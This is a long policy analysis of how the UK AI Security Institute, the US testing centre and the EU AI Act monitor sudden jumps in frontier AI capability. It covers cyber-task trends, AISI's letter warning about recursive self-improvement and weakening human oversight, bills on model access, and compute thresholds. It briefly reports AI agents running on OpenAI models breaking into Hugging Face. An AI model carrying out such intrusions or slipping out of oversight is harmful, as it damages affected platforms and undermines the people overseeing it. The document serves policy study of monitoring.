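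Safeguards against misuse had improved too, though unevenly. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of a model released six months earlier. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. A monitor therefore has to record a dangerous ability even if the public version of the model refuses to use it.

Most of these findings compare only two dates, which is not enough to identify a jump. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent might have come from a single model or from a dozen small improvements. The charts help, because each has a line that steps upward whenever a model sets a new record. But AISI intended the report to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers, so it is a poor catalogue of jumps. Some of the milestones, such as the first feasible protocol, are important but are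 thresholds that a steady trend would also have crossed.

The report also warns that scaffolding can distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of programming tasks, the best outside scaffolding in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent compared with the best model in a basic set-up. Historically, even the strongest new model in a basic set-up did not match the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who compared those two could record a decline in capability even though the underlying model had improved.

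### When the cyber trend steepened

AISI comes closest to detecting a capability jump by measuring the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It borrowed METR's method but used experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, whereas METR mostly times people doing the tasks. The Trends Report found that the length at which models succeed half the time had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length grows about 11-fold in 28 months, for example from six minutes to a little over an hour.

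By February 2026, with newer models included, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both the old trend and the new one. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also reports a fall from eight months to under five, with faster improvement since.

Whether a new model counts as a sudden advance depends on the baseline, as it did for o1-preview on Epoch's index. Suppose the record is one hour, and six months later a model reaches three hours.

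| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Expected length after six months | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| How far ahead of trend a three-hour result is | about 7 months | about 1½ months |

This imaginary model would be a strong candidate for a jump when compared with the older trend, but its result might be ordinary scatter around the newer one. A model that beats both trends, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, is better evidence of a jump because the result does not depend on which trend the analyst prefers.

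AISI was nevertheless cautious about calling this a new trend. Results from two models can't show whether progress has entered a faster trend or jumped once before returning to its old pace, so results from later models are needed. AISI also describes its tests as a "narrow cyber suite", so the finding may not extend to other kinds of hacking, let alone other fields. The finding also depends on estimated task lengths, and errors in the estimates for the few longest tasks would most affect the results for the newest models.

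AISI called its earlier figure of eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace before 2026 may already have been faster. Part of the fall to 4.7 months could therefore reflect a better estimate rather than a real acceleration. The eight-month figure also refers to 50 per cent success. The doubling time is the same at 80 per cent if the ratio between the two horizons stays constant as models improve, but the 80 per cent horizon will grow faster if new models become more consistent as well as more able.

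The finding changed again when the government presented it to the public. In April 2026 two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter urging businesses to improve their cyber defences. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the government said AISI's recent tests indicated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. Over two years, doubling every four months implies growth of 64 times, compared with about 34 times for doubling every 4.7 months. The ministers' wording also generalised a result from one set of tests to cyber capabilities as a whole. A programme with a duty to report could give ministers a standard sentence that states the range, the success level and the tasks.

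Even so, AISI noticed the change within months and told ministers, who acted on it. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had hoped for in 2021.

### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. The government published their letter the next day. The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that existing safety techniques had serious limits, and that there was no reliable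 evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The letter drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups, according to Inc. Russia, a business publication. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure measures how good the work was. Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

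The directors also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and undetected mistakes could affect the next generation of models.

Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A government that tests models shortly before launch could therefore learn of a jump in capability long after it happened, when the model may already have helped to build its successor. AISI's privileged access reduces this delay only as far as each company allows.

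The directors acknowledged several reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence that AISI passed on to the prime minister also came from the developers' own measurements.

Burnham quoted the letter to MPs on the day it came out. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wanted governments to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should report risks and incidents, that independent experts should check them, and that AI should be kept from bad actors. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and make its expertise available to other countries.

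The responses were quick, but none gave AISI new powers. Inc. Russia describes the standards being prepared as voluntary, and 10 Downing Street says Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent. Some commentators thought he had taken up the subject late. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who wrote that it took the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

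AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to. He might have kept it private, and nothing obliges AISI to send another. A statute could require a monitoring programme to report to Parliament on fixed dates, and within days of any result that passed an agreed threshold.

### Whether AISI needs legal powers

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, amid an American request to withhold them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to share a model.

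The Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced institute of its kind in the world. It added that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week. Both statements can be true, but if the developer of one of two new frontier models refuses testing, AISI can test only the other, whatever its budget. It would then lack results for one of the newest models, where a jump in capability would appear.

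MPs have since asked for legislation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training, and delay or forbid a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable.

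The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. By contrast, a Labour writer in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes a law against pursuing AI more capable than people and suggests AISI as the natural regulator because it already has the expertise. The writer notes that Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and criticises the government for having introduced no bill more than a year after taking office.

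A single body would be cheaper and would not have to compete with a second agency for scarce specialists. But AISI's present access depends partly on trust. Companies show it how they develop their models, and they may show less to a body that can fine them or block a release. An institute that enforced the rules might also find it awkward to report that a model it had cleared turned out to be dangerous. The committee's design avoids some of these problems if the regulator can compel access and share it with AISI. If AISI still had to rely on companies to volunteer their models, the new law would not close the gap in its record.

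Ministers had not settled the matter by the autumn of 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A law would also have limited reach, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give the government some leverage, because developers want British customers. But a developer could launch late in Britain or not at all, and AISI would then lose sight of the model unless the law also covered models not yet on sale.

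Parliament has had trouble getting access to AISI. In July 2026 the same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. Almost two months passed without a confirmed date. When AISI replied, it proposed a day in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete in a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that public institutions were not expected to treat Parliament in this way. He asked for an answer by 15 September. A slow reply is less serious than a withheld model, but MPs who cannot question AISI have few ways to check a body that keeps many of its tests secret.

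## The American testing centre

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the US government could require by law the access that Britain can only request, but it has not done so. Its testing centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, like AISI, depends on voluntary agreements. The centre is much smaller than AISI, has had three names in three years, and stopped publishing its results in the summer of 2026.

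### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit where Britain founded its own. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it began with $10 million and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It was meant to test models and develop technical standards, but it had no power to regulate.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. FedScoop thought the centre's main role looked much the same. But it now paid more attention to foreign rivals. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST presented a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a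 response to the plan.

In the autumn of 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task is in tension with monitoring, because a worrying test result could strengthen the case for the foreign rules the centre is supposed to resist.

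No statute sets out the centre's duties, which is why a commerce secretary can rename and redirect it at will.

### What the centre has measured

In 2024 the centre and AISI published joint reports on two unreleased American models. Since then the centre has mainly assessed Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, is among the most detailed of these assessments. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's permission to test it.

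Staff ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that the set-up worked. The main test used nine benchmarks in five fields. Staff had committed to the set in advance so that they could not pick benchmarks to suit the results, and they kept scaffolding and computing budgets comparable across models. Two of the benchmarks, a set of abstract puzzles and PortBench, were not public. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

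| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

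The overall score comes from a simpler relative of Epoch AI's method, without separate slopes. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the formula can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability)/400))

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. The three models score almost the same on the mathematics and science tests, so most of the difference comes from the other fields.

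The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked comparable to American models only two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed its apparent lag by about six months, which is a good argument for a public body that fixes its tests in advance. The centre also compared costs on seven benchmarks and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

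The same scale could help detect capability jumps. If DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the best American model of eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5 was the best when the centre ran its tests, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The uncertainty in comparing two scores is about 40 points, less than a month of progress. A model that beat the record by 300 points after two months would be roughly three months ahead of that trend. This rate is crude because it uses only two models, but the centre has tested 35 for its chart and fitted trend lines to the leading ones. It has publicly used those lines to show how far China is behind, and could also have used them to report whether any American model had departed from the trend.

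CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to an American model six months older, and in cyber ability to one four months older. Some of China's apparent catching up since DeepSeek V4 Pro may come from a change of tests. The table of results for GLM-5.2 has no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weaker areas, and the overall score may have left it out too.

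The GLM-5.2 assessment also includes results that an outside tracker would struggle to obtain. The centre tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 led by 71 to 66. An analyst with only the ExploitBench results might have recorded a jump for Mythos Preview that did not appear in the hacking challenges.

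NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. The centre was faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released that model on 17 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared within a week.

### Money, directors and the end of publication

Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund also gave it a $10 million loan, which is spread over two years and does not provide a lasting budget.

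Its leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. The reason was his earlier work as a researcher at Anthropic, according to the Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting director.

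In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The White House also had the centre take down an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The centre continued testing in private. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments show that the June halt was incomplete, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The reports still had not resumed in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

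Both exceptions concerned Chinese models that anyone could download. Outside researchers can test such models themselves, but few can examine unreleased American models, so the public lost most from the silence about those.

### Closer to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

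Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a result. But a government can mute a finding by not publishing it, and outsiders then cannot tell whether the result was reassuring or alarming.

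Political pressure can also work against companies. Burns lost his post over a connection to a developer that the administration was feuding with. A White House that controlled publication could suppress bad results for a company it liked and release them for one it disliked. Either choice would distort a catalogue of capability jumps, even if every measurement in it were accurate.

Supporters of the move argue that staff who work near the president could gain prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support part of this argument. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that the centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier and that Fall had been briefed on it, but this work seems to have had little effect on the decision.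 Cabinet members and the president's close advisers made the decision among themselves. Whittlestone and Clark had warned of this kind of disconnect between testing and decisions.

Still, the centre could have both access to the president and freedom to publish. A law could let staff brief the White House as soon as they find a sudden advance, while requiring them to publish at least a redacted result by a fixed date. It could also give the director a fixed term. The arrangement reported in 2026 is informal, so it provides access without a publication requirement or a fixed term for the director.

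### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role to other agencies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

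Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order requires no licence, permit or clearance for a new model, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* notes. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). By October the centre was involved in the framework.

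The threshold gives officials a rule for choosing models, but it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could advance suddenly in biology without becoming a covered model. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check the threshold or see whether officials later change it. Thirty days is also short, since running all three tiers of AISI's testing could take longer.

Although the order's terms are voluntary, the government can still apply considerable pressure, as it did when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models and later asked for new models to be withheld from Britain. But it applied that pressure case by case, which does not produce a regular series of measurements.

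### Three bills in Congress

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would put the centre into law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report to the government, and the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require them to submit their models for review.

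| | June order | Science Committee's bill | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must provide | Nothing, though they may offer access | Nothing new | A report on each new frontier model, and reports of serious incidents | Access to covered models and details of training, safety tests and release plans |
| Who receives it | Federal agencies | The centre, under voluntary agreements | The public and a federal under secretary | The NSA |
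| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No deadline | Model reports by release, incident reports within set periods | Before release, for a review of 30 days and possibly 30 more |
| Money | None known | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | None known | None known |
| Numeric coverage target | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Position on 1 December 2026 | In force | Through committee, no House vote known | Before committees, one sponsor revising it | Before committees |

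The Science Committee's bill would mainly protect the existing centre by giving it a legal basis. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more powers. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year, twice the centre's regular budget but well below AISI's. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law each year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost.

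Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill would require developers to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. They could redact trade secrets and security information. They would have to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

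The bill's thresholds determine who must comply and which harms count. According to PolicyRisk, the revenue thresholds are $50 million and, for very large developers, $5 billion. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed such a risk in an emergency, according to BillTrack50. None of these thresholds determines how many models the government must test. The bill could still help a monitor work out its coverage, because developers above the thresholds would have to register and report on each new model, which would give officials a nearly complete list.

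The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the checking to licensed private auditors, whereas the American AI Security Act would give the work to the federal government. Josh Gottheimer, the security bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk. The review would also apply to substantial changes after release, so it could catch some jumps in capability from improving an existing model.

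If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed reviewer could let a model through without finishing the tests. Sixty days would allow time for expert probing if the agency had enough people. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, and their effect would depend largely on how it defined a covered model and a substantial modification.

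### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by the end of the present Congress will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that lawmakers could combine the AI package for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the eleven bills the Science Committee approved had reached the House floor by then.

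By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to Politico's account, relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would leave stricter state laws in place, widen incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The disclosures and audits would give the government information about the kind of acceleration that worried AISI's directors in their November letter, before it appeared in a released model.

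Trahan may need Republican votes even in the new Congress. The Democrats have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a mandatory scheme, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The Science Committee's bill has the broadest support so far, but it would let companies decide whether to show the centre their models.

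## The European Union's legal duty to report

The European Union has made reporting compulsory, while Britain and the United States rely on voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their largest models, test those models, and report serious incidents. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, so it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as European firms such as Mistral. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

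### From the compute threshold to the list

The Act's strictest duties apply to "providers" (companies that put a model on the market) whose models pose "systemic risk". Systemic risk covers large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can establish this with benchmarks and other tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

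A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. These arguments must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself once it finds out. These duties also apply to open-source models.

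The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would be close to an official register of frontier models, but a catalogue of capability jumps would also need test scores. A provider that relies on the compute threshold has to show only how much computing it used, so its notification need not include any scores.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to the articles on the threshold, notification or evaluation.

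### Tests and incident reports

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

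A voluntary Code of Practice makes these general duties more specific. As published in 2025, its safety and security chapter asks companies to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it. It also asks them to first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Until Europe has a common technical standard, companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

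The Act does not prescribe a fixed set of tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them, which would make the reports easier to interpret. But unless the AI Office sets common tests, it may receive hundreds of pages from two companies and still be unable to tell which model is more capable.

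The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. The European Commission expects providers to notify it while they are still developing a systemic-risk model. But a company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could argue that the Act did not apply. AISI's directors worried about this kind of internal use in their November letter.

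### Alerts and inspections

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. Panel members can use information they gathered themselves, so a striking result from METR or Epoch AI could support an alert. A simple majority of members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes, which may be slow to collect just after a model's release. After an alert, the Commission may investigate but does not have to.

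The European Commission's *Article 92* text also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when a provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and any access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

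METR, by contrast, gets only the access each company offers. A provider that defies the Commission risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with sales of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement.

These powers go well beyond those of AISI or the American centre. But the Act does not oblige the AI Office to test every model it learns about, or to repeat its tests. In Whittlestone and Clark's terms, the Commission has the powers of an auditor but would have to choose to act as a monitor. Martino Lena reports that Hungary wants to go further and place EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

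### The first four months of enforcement

There is no known published list of systemic-risk models, and no known count of the models providers have notified to the Commission. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission knows about every model above the threshold.

An outside check on a different duty gives a rough idea of how well providers comply. Every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, must publish a summary of its training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by 7 August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. On those figures, providers had published about two-thirds of the summaries due. The estimate leaves out models for which enforcement starts only in 2027.

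Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests on 26 August.

The Commission asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies that received them, and their number is unpublished. More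 than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

None of the safety questions Virkkunen described were about how capable the models were. The answers may show whether outside testers get enough access, which matters for monitoring, but they will not provide a series of capability measurements.

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office has also invited contractors to bid for technical work, including evaluating AI agents. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. No budget for the AI Office's monitoring work is known, so its cost cannot be compared with AISI's. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate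 its few staff on the developers of the most capable models.

Panel members serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. National governments insisted on having at least one expert from each member state and on reserving 48 of the 60 seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) feared that such quotas would bring in generalists, and wanted members experienced in uncovering what models can do. The Commission's appointees do include specialists in capability evaluation.

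On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement. No qualified alert is known to have followed, but the panel could have sent one privately, because the Act's article on alerts does not require anyone to publish them.

The Act's incident reporting was tested early, in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

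### How a jump could pass below the threshold

The threshold works best when the most capable models are also those that took the most computing to train, but the two groups could differ.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text (a word or part of one). Running the finished model takes about two. Suppose the best existing model has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The training took 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold, so the developer notified the Commission. The model solves 30 per cent of a set of hard programming tasks, and if the trend continues, the next record will be 40 per cent.

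A rival then builds a model one-tenth the size, using a more efficient training method followed by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers. Finally, the rival lets the model try each task ten times and keeps any answer that passes an automatic check.

| Step | Total training compute | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient training on 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^24 | 15% |
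| Distillation on 1 trillion tokens of answers | 7.3 × 10^24 | 20% |
| Ten attempts at each task | 7.3 × 10^24 | 89% |

The total for distillation includes generating the answers with the larger model. The last figure assumes that every attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10. The smaller model is so small that ten of its attempts take about as much computing as one attempt by the larger model.

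Real models often fail the same task again and again, so 89 per cent is too optimistic. But even half the gain from repeated attempts would bring the score to about 55 per cent, well above the predicted 40. The training compute is still more than a quarter below the threshold. The first developer could also give its larger model ten attempts and raise its score without crossing any new threshold.

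The Commission's guidelines address this problem for smaller variants of larger models, which still count as general-purpose if the original did, according to Technology's Legal Edge. That would make little difference here, because the rival's model is already far above the 10^23 operations that the guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It still escapes the presumption of systemic risk.

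The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would include the rival's model, along with many ordinary ones. Raising it would exclude older models no longer at the frontier, but also more small, efficient models.

### What the threshold's defenders can say

Developers know how much computing they will use long before they know what a model can do. According to the Act's recital 112, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing in advance, so a provider can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Benchmarks cannot provide such early notice because they require a model to test. This is an advantage for the largest training runs, and AISI has no right to similar notice. But officials who know that a large run is under way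 still cannot tell whether the resulting model will be on trend or far above it.

The defenders can also point out that the threshold is only a presumption, and that the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it affects the EU market in other ways. The rival in the invented case might have to notify the Commission without being asked, since its model outperforms the most advanced one.

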